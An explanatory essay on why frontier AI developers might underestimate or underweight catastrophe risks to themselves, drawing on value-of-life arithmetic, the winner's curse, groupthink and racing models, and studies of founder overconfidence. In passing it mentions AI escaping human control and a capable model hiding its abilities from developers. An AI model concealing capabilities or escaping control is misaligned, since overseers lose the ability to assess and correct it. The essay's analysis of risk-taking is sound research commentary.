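# Why AI developers may underweight catastrophe risks they themselves would bear

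## The argument that developers will protect themselves

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the people who make decisions for those companies. Many researchers believe that such models could one day cause a global catastrophe or even human extinction, for example by escaping human control or by helping someone make a pandemic virus. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The heads of the three companies took the danger seriously enough to sign a public statement about it in 2023.

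In most industries, the people who decide how much risk to run do not live next to the plant. A catastrophe on this scale would kill everyone, including the developers' own executives, engineers and investors, and their children. Economists call harm to people other than the decision-maker an externality. The risk to the decision-maker is the self-borne risk, which here includes death. It gives developers a reason to be careful even without much outside pressure. Whether that reason is enough depends partly on how well they judge a danger to themselves, which no study has measured directly in frontier developers.

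### The argument in steps

1. A global AI catastrophe would kill the developer who caused it.
2. People avoid killing themselves.
3. So developers will stop, or fix the problem first, when the risk is high.

Rohin Shah gave a careful version of this argument in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student. He now heads Google DeepMind's team on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a very roughly 90% chance that humanity would avoid being wiped out by AI working against it, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually and researchers would properly fix failures as they arose. He expected this partly because extinction would be just as bad for the researchers as for everyone else.

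When his interviewers asked about competitive pressure, Shah rejected the usual comparison with a nuclear standoff, because a nuclear power needs to be able to hurt the other side, while an AI disaster hurts whoever causes it. Even if the United States and China each thought the first to reach AGI would win everything, extinction would still be worse than losing, so he expected "significantly less risky behavior."

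Yann LeCun, then at Meta, put it more bluntly when he told the BBC, "If you realize it's not safe you just don't build it," according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared people who fear catastrophe to people who imagine engineers in 1960 putting a thousand passengers on an untested transatlantic jet. A reply to LeCun, *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, argued that the real disagreement was about how much warning developers would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

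Step 1 is hard to dispute for extinction, but it is weaker for smaller disasters, since money buys some protection. The argument's main weakness is the move from step 2 to step 3. People often accept small risks of death for pay, for pleasure, or to save ten minutes on a journey. Applying this point to AI, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns against treating the fact that a scenario involves "someone knowingly risking death" as strong evidence that it will never happen, especially if the risk seems small and the upside great. Self-preservation makes developers cautious only in proportion to the danger they perceive to their own lives.

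### One life against eight billion

Suppose first that a developer judges the risk perfectly. US agencies that write safety rules use a value of about $10 million per statistical life, which reflects how much money people will give up for small reductions in their risk of dying. Jones applies this value to AI. Avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth $100,000 to one person (1% × $10 million), or $800 trillion across 8 billion people.

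Suppose six months of extra testing would remove that one percentage point of risk but cost the developer personally $1 million in lost share value. The testing would be worth $800 trillion to the world but only $100,000 to the developer, so a selfish developer would skip it even with flawless judgment.

The dollar figures are too unreliable to take literally at this scale. The $10 million is an average for Americans, and most of the world's people are much poorer. A sum of $100,000 exceeds annual US output per person, about $85,000, and nobody could pay $800 trillion, which is several times the world's annual output. Values that work for small risks also become less accurate for large ones. Jones's simple approximation of the best level of spending on AI safety gave 40% of GDP, which he called too large for the approximation to be valid. Solving the same model numerically gave 15.8%. All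 these sums leave out future generations.

The developer's share of the expected loss is more reliable than the dollar amounts. If all lives count the same, that share is one eight-billionth, whatever a life is worth. It remains tiny even if a wealthy founder values their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the official figure. One percentage point of risk would then cost the founder $100 million, one eight-millionth of the $800 trillion it would cost the world. At that valuation, a $1 billion gain from a launch would offset a 10% chance of the founder's death.

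Developers who care about other people give catastrophe risks more weight, but still too little. Katja Grace's *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a person who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project, and who sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. This person values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so avoiding a 1% chance of losing that future is worth less to them than a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would set their career back by more than that, so they deploy the model.

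Competition also discourages caution. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors, while society at large gets the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this mismatch as an ordinary market failure, in which a product does more harm to society than to its maker.

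Self-interest still gives people some reason to reduce the risk. In most of the cases Jones modelled, purely selfish people would want to spend at least 1% of GDP a year on doing so, provided everyone paid together. A chief executive has an advantage over an individual acting alone, because shareholders pay for most of the precautions that keep the chief executive alive. How far this offsets the attraction of the potential rewards is unknown.

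### Misjudging the risk

The argument can also fail because the developer misjudges the probability of catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists overconfidence and the winner's curse among the distortions in frontier AI, a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Under the winner's curse, whoever moves first tends to be whoever misjudged the most. "Overconfidence" covers several different mistakes, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support another.

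Overestimation means thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A company overestimates itself if it expects its safety tests to catch 95% of dangerous behaviours when they catch 70%. Overplacement means wrongly thinking oneself better than others. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are mistaken. A developer can overplace itself while being pessimistic about AI in general, for instance if it fears the technology in anyone's hands but its own.

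Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate. A developer who puts the risk between 1% and 3%, when the evidence would support anything from 0.1% to 40%, will see little point in another year of testing. Overprecision can also make a person far too certain of doom. Optimism bias is a tendency to underestimate the probability of bad outcomes, whether or not they depend on one's own skill. For example, a developer might underestimate the chance that terrorists would misuse a rival's model, which the developer does not control.

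Suppose the true risk is 10% but the developer believes it is 1%. At $10 million per life, the developer values the risk to their own life at $100,000 instead of $1 million. This tenfold error needs a different remedy from the externality, though it looks minor next to the externality's factor of eight billion. A law that somehow charged developers for all the harm they risked would deal with the externality, but developers would still prepare for only a tenth of the danger. Likewise, a developer who valued every life on Earth as much as their own would impose no externality in the economist's sense, but could still kill everyone by underestimating the risk.

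### Why a developer might go ahead anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would almost certainly kill everyone, expect readers to object that developers would be destroying themselves. "If everyone dies, they die too," they write in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some outsiders conclude that the professed fear is a publicity stunt. Goedecke disagrees in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, arguing that many AI researchers sincerely hold the belief and have spelled it out for two decades. If he is right, there are four explanations to consider for why a developer would see the danger and proceed.

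A developer's estimate of the risk may be too low. Yudkowsky and Soares blame optimism bias and the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go more smoothly than such projects usually do. They compare AI companies to contractors who have never built a bridge, dismiss engineers' letters about the retaining walls, and promise at most a 20% chance of trouble. Self-interest can also lower the estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a human tendency to "wear blinders" and think what suits us. However, the bridge comparison assumes that the critics' warnings are correct, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

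Developers may also estimate the risk correctly but give it little weight in their decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some executives accept the arguments in the abstract without picturing their own friends dead. What people say, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. A company can also give the risk little weight even if everyone there feels the danger. In December 2025, Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that outsiders should model AI companies as "apathetic". He said the companies do care, but a model like Google's Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change made for safety can interfere with the others in unforeseen ways. The safety team's good judgment may therefore have little effect on what the company releases.

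A developer may also accept the risk for the potential benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which stands for old age and all other causes of death. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence brings rejuvenation medicine. Launching with a risk *x* of universal death raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when the risk is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. These limits consider only average life expectancy. In other models in the paper, waiting for safer technology is often better than launching at once.

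The prospect of greater wealth justifies less extinction risk than the prospect of longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, it is worth running the AI for 40 years, at a total risk of about one in three, to become 55 times richer. If the benefit of extra consumption diminishes faster, as economists often assume, the acceptable total risk falls to between 2% and 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, stopping at once is the best choice in every version of this simple model. Large risks become acceptable again if AI also reduces mortality, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. For someone who accepts such a bet, self-interest favors building AI, so step 2 of the self-interest argument no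 longer leads to step 3.

The last explanation is that the developer thinks abstaining would barely change the total risk. If the world faces a 20% chance of catastrophe with the founder's company in the race and 19.5% without it, quitting lowers the founder's risk by half a percentage point, worth $50,000 at the official value of life. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an OpenAI researcher who reasons that OpenAI would carry on if they quit, and that Google would carry on if OpenAI stopped. Senior people may not have much more influence. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if Sam Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him.

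In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) formalizes this reasoning as a race. If the winner's prize is worth 100, the loser gets nothing, and the expected loss from catastrophe is 300 for both players whoever deploys, then going first yields 100 − 300 = −200 and letting the rival go first yields −300. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so each player rushes however large it is, although both would prefer that nobody deployed. Tan also finds that players who fully count their own expected loss still deploy too early for society, because in a two-player game the loss to society is twice what either player counts.

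The result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, that its deployment would be just as dangerous, and that second place is worth almost nothing. These are strong assumptions, and Shah disputes the last because he expects capabilities to improve continuously, with no moment at which anyone has won. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose before the race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint can hold once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. So the deterrent Shah described in 2019 may restrain people deciding whether to start a race but not people already in one.

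Developers underweight a risk to themselves only if they estimate it too low, or estimate it soundly but give it little weight. Those who knowingly take a gamble, or who rightly see that quitting would achieve nothing, have made no error about their own danger, though their choice may still be unethical. In practice, these categories overlap. Someone who knowingly gambles still has to estimate the odds, and that estimate may be too low. A developer who says that someone will build the technology anyway often adds that it had better be someone careful, which may be overplacement, an exaggerated belief that one is better than others.

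### What evidence would tell them apart

Extinction can't be used to check whether developers' estimates of the risk are too low, because it happens at most once and nobody would be left to compare the estimates with the outcome. Researchers could instead ask developers to predict smaller things, such as security breaches, the failures of their next model or the date by which they will solve a given safety problem, then compare the answers with events and with the forecasts of people who have no stake. Consistently optimistic errors would point to bias, though a person can be too optimistic about deadlines and still be realistic about the risk of death.

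If developers give the risk too little weight rather than misjudging its probability, their forecasts will be accurate but won't guide what they do. A developer might raise their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 20% without changing the budget or launch date, even though they would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. That pattern alone proves little, because someone willing to accept a risk of up to 97% would not react to the change either. It helps to ask developers in advance what level of risk would make them stop, and then see what they do when their own estimate passes it.

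A developer who is gambling on AI for the chance of a longer life should be more eager the more they stand to gain. On Bostrom's reasoning, the old and the ill have the most to gain from speed, so a seventy-year-old developer should be in more of a hurry than a thirty-year-old, and both should lose interest if the hope of longer life faded. Such a developer would also go ahead without any rivals. A developer who builds only because others will should want a treaty to make the others stop, and should stop once they verifiably had. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument against developers who cite China, saying that a person who truly thought both outcomes horrible would at least raise the subject of a treaty.

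Asking developers for their reasons will not settle much. In June 2025 Elon Musk explained his entry into the AI race by saying that it was "happening whether I do it or not", and added that even if it turned out badly he would like to be alive to see it. The first remark fits a belief that abstaining is futile and the second fits a willingness to gamble, and he may well have both motives.

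## How selection, competition and shared denial can lower perceived risk

A developer can underestimate a danger while reasoning carefully and wanting to know the truth, for example through the winner's curse. A similar effect arises when a single developer picks the most promising of several safety plans. People may also put bad news out of mind because it frightens them, and this habit can spread through a group. Competition, by contrast, can make developers take more risk even if they all see the danger clearly.

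### The most optimistic developer goes first

The winner's curse gets its name from auctions. Suppose ten companies bid for an oil field, each relying on its own geologists to estimate the field's value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the company that made it is likely to win and overpay. Armstrong (2016) explains this in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* by noting that every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

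In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) extend the idea to decisions that affect everyone. They imagine a group whose members could each take some step alone, such as publishing dangerous research, and would do so only if they thought it would benefit the world. A harmful step will then be taken if just one member wrongly thinks it beneficial. In 1859, for example, the grazier Thomas Austin took a step many others could have taken and brought wild rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do "little harm". The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

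Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, but it also applies to developers who care only about their own survival, because a global catastrophe would threaten them all equally. A developer who caused a catastrophe by misjudging the risk would also kill the competitors who had judged it correctly, whereas a bidder who overpays at an auction hurts only itself.

Suppose the true risk that a new model causes a catastrophe is 20%. Five developers estimate it independently. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds fall between 10% and 30%. Each developer will release the model if its estimate is below 10%.

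An estimate that low is at least one standard deviation out, which happens 16% of the time. If each of *N* developers has a chance *p* of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For five developers this is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 8%. Developers who go ahead believe, on average, that the risk is about 5%, a quarter of the true figure. (The bell curve allows a few impossible estimates below zero, but they hardly affect these results.)

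If frontier developers turned out to be more optimistic than other experts, selection alone could explain the difference, so their optimism would not prove that money or ambition had distorted their judgment.

The result changes a lot with the number of developers, how far they share the same errors, and how they decide:

| Version of the example | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| One developer | 16% |
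| Five developers, independent estimates | 58% |
| Ten developers, independent estimates | 82% |
| Five developers, estimates with a correlation of 0.5 | 41% |
| Five developers, identical estimates | 16% |
| Five developers, each requiring an estimate below 1.7% | 16% |
| Five developers, majority vote | 3% |

Frontier developers hire from the same small pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their errors are probably correlated. Correlation makes it less likely that one developer will be far more optimistic than the rest. But if all five make the same mistake, comparing their estimates will not reveal it.

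Developers could correct for the effect on their own. Experienced bidders lower their bids to allow for the winner's curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar correction for a step that anyone in a group could take, in which each person asks how good the step would be if everyone else had judged it less favorably. In the five-developer example, lowering the cut-off from 10% to 1.7% brings the chance of release back to what it would be with a single developer. The required caution grows quickly with the size of the group. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each person in a group of two should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each person in a group of four should wait for at least one standard deviation.

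Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations, which require knowing roughly how many others could act and how much their estimates vary. A group can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

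A vote among developers might still be too optimistic, because people who judged a technology too dangerous may never have learned to build it. Suppose fifty people assess the technology in the example, and only those who put the risk below 10% start companies. About eight would do so, and all of them would vote to proceed. Some people enter AI because they fear it, which weakens this selection effect.

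*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support a general rule of deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them, and that their principle would probably have told Daniel Ellsberg not to leak the Pentagon Papers. When a project is safe, it helps that one bold person can start it. But this objection concerns whether acting alone does more good than harm overall. Whoever sees the least risk in a project is still the most likely to start it, and a good record with recoverable mistakes offers little reassurance when a mistake could cause extinction.

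The curse applies most clearly when one developer can act alone, for example by releasing a model that the others would hold back. If all five would release it, selection among them doesn't explain the decision, but selection among the people who might have founded such companies still could.

### Choosing the plan one overrates

A developer with no competitors could make a similar mistake. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) considers people who choose the action they think most likely to succeed. They overrate some actions and underrate others, so they are more likely to choose one they overrated.

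Suppose a developer has four plans for keeping a model under control, each with an 80% chance of working. Its estimates of that chance are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the four estimates averages about 90%, so a developer that chooses that plan would put the risk of failure at about 10%, when it is actually 20%. With ten plans, it would put the risk at about 5%. Because the plans are equally good, the error does harm only if the developer goes ahead at a perceived risk of 10% but would have stopped at 20%.

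A developer who knew how unreliable its estimates were would lower its estimate for the plan that looked best. The people in Van den Steen's model do not, because they start from different beliefs and each trusts their own. They are rational in that they make the best use of new evidence from those beliefs.

The same mechanism produces overplacement. If each developer picks the plan it thinks is best, its competitors' plans will usually look worse to it, and it will expect to do better than they do. Van den Steen also finds that people who choose this way credit success to their own choices and blame failure on outside events, so a developer like this would learn little from an accident.

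The mechanism also leads to overprecision. Van den Steen (2010) gives a separate reason in *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*. People rely most on evidence they think is precise, and they often overestimate its precision. More data tends to make this worse. A developer that ran a hundred more safety tests might therefore become more overconfident, at least if it overrated what such tests can detect.

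### Mistakes in the same direction

So far we have assumed that each developer is as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it. But psychologists have documented several habits that could lower every developer's estimate. These habits matter most where developers lack good tests and have to rely on impressions.

A developer might fail to notice that a model is powerful enough to escape human control, and a capable model might also hide its abilities. In 1975, Ellen Langer described the "illusion of control," in which people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. Presson and Benassi's 1996 review covered 53 experiments on it. This tendency is worrying in someone who must judge whether a system can be controlled.

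Alternatively, the developer might recognize the model's power but wrongly believe that its goals are safe. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of 208 experiments found that people reliably tend to like things more as they become familiar with them, so months of working with a model could make it seem more trustworthy than it is. Keil and colleagues found in 2000 that software teams tend to keep working on failing projects, so a developer might stick with a design that it should abandon. None of this research tested people assessing catastrophic risks from AI, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

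Even a small shared bias would add to the effect of selection. If it lowered every estimate in the five-developer example by 5 points, the chance that a given developer would go ahead would rise from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one would do so from 58% to 84%. If release required a majority vote, its chance would rise from 3% to 17%.

### When denial spreads

People may also believe what they would like to be true. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) shows how a little optimism can benefit a person: hope makes the present more pleasant, while a slightly wrong belief usually leads to only slightly worse decisions. This explains why individuals might be too optimistic, but not why optimism would spread between them.

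*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) shows when denial can become shared. It models people working on a joint project who all receive the same news about its prospects. Each person can accept bad news or put it out of mind, and feels hope or dread while waiting for the outcome. How each person fares depends partly on their own work and partly on everyone else's.

In a hypothetical project with five members, each will gain 1 if conditions are good and lose 2 if conditions are bad and everyone carries on anyway. Each member's own work accounts for a fifth of their gain or loss, and their colleagues' work for the rest. The chance of good conditions was 80% at the start, but now bad news arrives.

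1. If the colleagues accept the news, they stop work. A member who also accepts it expects to gain and lose nothing. Denying it would raise that expectation by 1 at most.
2. If the colleagues deny the news and carry on, a member who accepts it expects to lose 1.6, four-fifths of 2, and can't prevent it. By denying the news, the member can return to the original expectation of a gain of 0.4 (80% × 1 − 20% × 2). This is an improvement of 2.
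3. Suppose feelings about the future count 0.3 times as much as what eventually happens. Denial is then worth at most 0.3 among realistic colleagues and 0.6 among colleagues in denial.
4. Denial costs 0.45 in both cases, because the member keeps working. This consists of 0.05 in effort and 0.4 in damage from the member's own work.

Each member will therefore follow the others in accepting or denying the news, because their denial makes the truth more painful. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It does not require anyone to copy their colleagues or to think them better informed. When colleagues' optimism does some good, as in a sports team that refuses to give up, their denial makes the truth less painful, so each member has less reason to deny it.

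In general, shared realism and shared denial can both sustain themselves if people care about their feelings to a suitable intermediate degree and

(1 − *q*)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

where *q* is the initial chance of good conditions, θ_H and θ_L are the results in good and bad conditions, and 1 − α is the share of a person's result that depends on others. The left side measures the ordinary appeal of denial, and the right side the damage done by other people's denial. In the example, they are 0.6 and 1.6.

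In Bénabou's model, a personal stake also makes bad news hard to face, which answers Shah's argument that developers will be careful because they would die too. Denial spreads most easily when people share a fate and have few ways to escape it. An employee who fears that their company will go bankrupt can look for another job, but resigning offers no escape from a global catastrophe. Bénabou also considers groups especially prone to denial if they work on new, complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of disaster.

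People with more influence have more reason to be realistic, because their denial does more damage to their own prospects. A chief executive should therefore have more reason to face the facts than a junior engineer, but the chief executive's attitude also matters more to everyone else. In Bénabou's model of a hierarchy, employees suffer badly from a manager's mistakes while the manager suffers little from theirs, so both realism and denial spread mainly from the top down.

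Worse news can break a group's denial by making mistakes more harmful. But if members' fates are closely tied, or they were very confident to begin with, worse news can also frighten a previously realistic group into denial. The group may then refuse to listen to dissenters, even though it would have been wise to protect them in advance. That protection makes denial less attractive because the bad news is more likely to come up again.

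Some evidence supports the individual behavior that the model assumes. Bénabou cites experiments by Eil and Rao in which people who learned how they ranked on intelligence or looks underreacted to bad news but responded nearly correctly to good news. Many people also refuse tests for HIV or for genes that raise the risk of cancer, even when the results are anonymous. The medical examples are closer to a developer's situation because the person's own life is at risk. But they involve individuals, and when Bénabou wrote, no formal study had tested such denial across a whole firm or market. His evidence about organizations came from case studies and official inquiries, such as those into NASA's two space shuttle disasters.

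The model also assumes that the project looked worthwhile before the bad news, so it applies to developers who began with high hopes for AI but not to those who always thought it was a bad bet.

### Racing without any illusions

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) show that developers can choose a dangerously low level of safety without misjudging anything. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster if it wins. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

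A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a competitor wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Capability varies randomly between 0 and µ, so a higher µ makes capability matter more relative to skimping on safety.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a competitor is worth *se*. The same cut costs the team ε/*n* in extra disaster risk, because it matters only if that team wins. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

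*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity raises the risk to 60%. Lowering the enmity from 0.5 to 0.4 eliminates the risk.

Every team in this model knows the risk exactly and counts a disaster as its own loss, so there are no biases to correct. Better information about the race can even increase the risk. In the 20% example, the risk rises to 44% if each team knows its own capability and to 45% if they all know everyone's, because a leader with a close competitor behind it has more reason to cut corners. Today's developers can compare their models on public benchmarks, so they are closer to these riskier cases.

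The model is highly simplified, with one winner, one decision about safety and no regulator, and Shah would dispute the idea of a single finish line. But speed is valuable even without a final winner. According to a commentary that Willison (2026) quoted in June, developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of extra testing uses up part of that time.

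UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a model in which companies sometimes support regulation, because rules that apply to every company reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. In markets with few competitors, giving companies more resources can also improve safety, because they can then work on it alongside new capabilities. A developer in denial about the risk would see less need for regulation or safety work.

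A race may also encourage denial. If competitors will carry on whatever a developer does, a developer who accepts that AI is dangerous has to live with a threat it can't remove. Denial is most attractive in Bénabou's model under these conditions. A developer might first skip precautions because of competition, and later come to believe that they weren't needed.

### How large the effects could be

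These models show that developers could underestimate a danger to themselves, but the size of the error depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In the five-developer example, reducing the standard deviation of the estimates from 10 points to 5 lowers the chance of release from 58% to 11%, while increasing it from 10 points to 20 raises the chance to 84%. Researchers could measure how much developers disagree, but they would need to know the true risk to measure an error that all the developers share.

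Whether developers underestimate or overestimate risk depends on the situation. Selection favors optimists when any one developer can go ahead alone. If any one developer could veto a release, the most pessimistic one would decide, and the group would be too cautious. Bénabou also notes that people who dread disappointment more than they enjoy hope would talk themselves into pessimism.

The result of his model also depends on how much people's feelings about the future matter to them. In the example, those feelings counted 0.3 times as much as the eventual outcome, and either shared realism or shared denial could last. At 0.2, shared denial would break down because the comfort would no longer outweigh the harm. At 0.5, shared realism would break down because people would be tempted into denial even if their colleagues were realistic.

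## Experiments and surveys on the confidence of founders and technologists

Most research on overconfident decision-makers concerns people who start ordinary businesses, such as shops and building firms. Like frontier developers, they stand to lose a lot if their judgment is wrong. But researchers can check their predictions within a few years.

### How new owners rate their odds

*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. About two-thirds had founded their business, and most of the rest had bought one. The typical owner had been in business for a year and worked at least 60 hours a week. About half had invested $20,000 or more, in 1985 dollars. The survey asked owners for the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds that "any business like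 yours" would.

| Odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 81% | 59% |
| Share of owners who said 5 in 10 or better | 95% | 78% |
| Share who said 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Share who said 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies had found that 50% to 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years, so Cooper and colleagues expected owners to put their own odds of success at 50% or less. They also expected better-prepared owners to be more optimistic. But nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, explained only 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves.

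The answers show two kinds of optimism. Of the 939 owners who were certain of their own success, 308 gave similar businesses no better than even odds, which looks like overplacement. Another 280 thought any business like theirs was certain to succeed. These owners were far too optimistic about their whole trade, but they did not think themselves better than others in it.

The comparison with survival rates exaggerates the owners' error, because most of these businesses had already survived for months. In one of the earlier studies, 34% of firms were gone after two years and 50% after five, so a firm that lasted two years had a 76% chance of lasting five (50 ÷ 66). A study by the US Department of Commerce implies a 54% chance of lasting from a year and a half to four and a half years. The owners' average of 81% is higher than both figures, but by much less than it first appears. The survey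 also did not define "succeeding", and the survival studies counted an owner who sold a thriving shop as a failure. High-technology firms seemed to last much longer than most, so a technology founder who gave the same answers might have been closer to the truth.

The gap between 81% and 59% doesn't depend on survival statistics. Part of the gap could still come from the wording if owners took "any business like yours" to include businesses that had folded in their first few months.

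### Founders may know more than the statistics

A 2010 study by Cassar followed 386 people who were still trying to start a business. On average, they estimated an 81% chance that their business would be operating. Five years after the first interview, 185 of the businesses (48%) were operating.

Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, argue that even this large gap could be consistent with good judgment. Of the 386 founders, 172 never opened, almost all because they gave up. Of the 214 who did open, 185 (86%) were still operating at the end. Chwolka and Raith suggest that founders investigate their market first and open only if the findings are encouraging. A founder who already had encouraging findings by the first interview would be right to expect about an 86% chance of success, so an answer of 81% would be slightly too cautious.

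They work this out with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence. Suppose that 58.5% of business ideas are sound, and that a founder's research gives the right verdict 81.9% of the time, whether the idea is good or bad. The research will then be encouraging in

0.585 × 0.819 + 0.415 × 0.181 = 55.4%

of cases, which is the share of founders who opened. Among those cases, the idea is sound 0.479 ÷ 0.554 = 86.5% of the time, which is the share of opened businesses that survived. Discouraging research would lower the chance of success to 24%.

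Chwolka and Raith's argument shows that an individual founder can reasonably expect to beat the average, but it explains less well why the average estimate was as high as 81%. That figure covers all 386 people, including the 168 who later gave up. Those with good early news should have expected better than 48% and the rest worse, but if everyone had judged correctly, their estimates would still have averaged about 48%. The argument would work if founders had answered on the assumption that their businesses would open. A shock that hurt many businesses at once could also make sound forecasts look too optimistic.

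### Confidence and the decision to start

Founders' confidence matters mainly because it can affect their behavior. *I think I can, I think I can* (Koellinger, Minniti and Schade, 2005) tested for such an effect using surveys of more than 40,000 people in 18 countries. The surveys asked whether respondents had the knowledge, skill and experience to start a business. Among entrepreneurs, 81% said yes, compared with 32% of everyone else. After allowing for age, income, education and other factors, people who said yes were 5.6 percentage points more likely to be starting a business at the time, a large difference given that only 6% of the sample were doing so.

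Skilled people should be more willing to start businesses, so this result alone is not evidence of bias. Koellinger and colleagues suspected bias for other reasons. About 55% of Hungarians and Argentines thought they had the skills to start a business, compared with 24% of Swedes and 11% of Japanese, and real ability is unlikely to vary that much. In Argentina, 64% of people with only secondary education thought they had the skills, compared with 33% of those who had gone on to graduate study. People who were starting a business were also more confident than those who had run one for years. The 2007 version of *I think I can, I think I can* adds that new businesses tended to be less likely to survive in the more confident countries.

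The country comparisons are the weakest part of this evidence. People in some cultures may be more modest when a stranger asks about their skills. Business survival also depends on the economy. If confidence brings more people into a market, more firms may fail because of the extra competition, even if everyone judged their own skill correctly.

A laboratory experiment avoids these problems. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) had groups of students decide whether to enter a market where only a few firms could profit. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, and every entrant below them lost $10. If four could profit, nine entrants would break even as a group (50 − 5 × 10 = 0), and ten would lose $10 overall. The ranks depended on chance in some rounds and on the players' test scores in others.

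More players entered when rank depended on skill than when it depended on chance. The prizes and losses were the same in both kinds of round, so a taste for gambling can't explain the difference. The effect was stronger when people had volunteered knowing that skill would count. Such volunteers tend to be good at the test, or at least to think they are, and each faced tougher opponents than usual. They failed to allow for this, a mistake that Camerer and Lovallo call "reference group neglect" and that resembles the winner's curse.

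An AI company could make the same mistake if it felt reassured by its unusually talented safety team when its competitors had recruited from the same few research groups. However, the players in the experiment were students with small sums at stake, and they had no colleagues or board to question their decisions.

Studies disagree about which type of overconfidence leads people to enter markets. The experiments of Cain, Moore and Haran point to overplacement more than overestimation. Vörös finds a link with overprecision in *Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation*, though Chwolka and Raith considered the evidence for such a link weak.

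### When most people can rate themselves above average

Many studies of overconfidence rely on the finding that far more than half of people place themselves in the top half of a group. In 2011 the economists Benoît and Dubra proved that this can happen without anyone making a mistake.

Suppose half of all founders are skilled, and that all the skilled founders and 60% of the unskilled get through their first year without a serious setback. Out of 100 founders, 80 will avoid a setback, and 50 of those 80 are skilled. Each of the 80 can correctly conclude that they have a 62.5% chance of being in the better half. A survey would then find that 80% of founders considered themselves better than average, even though none of them was biased.

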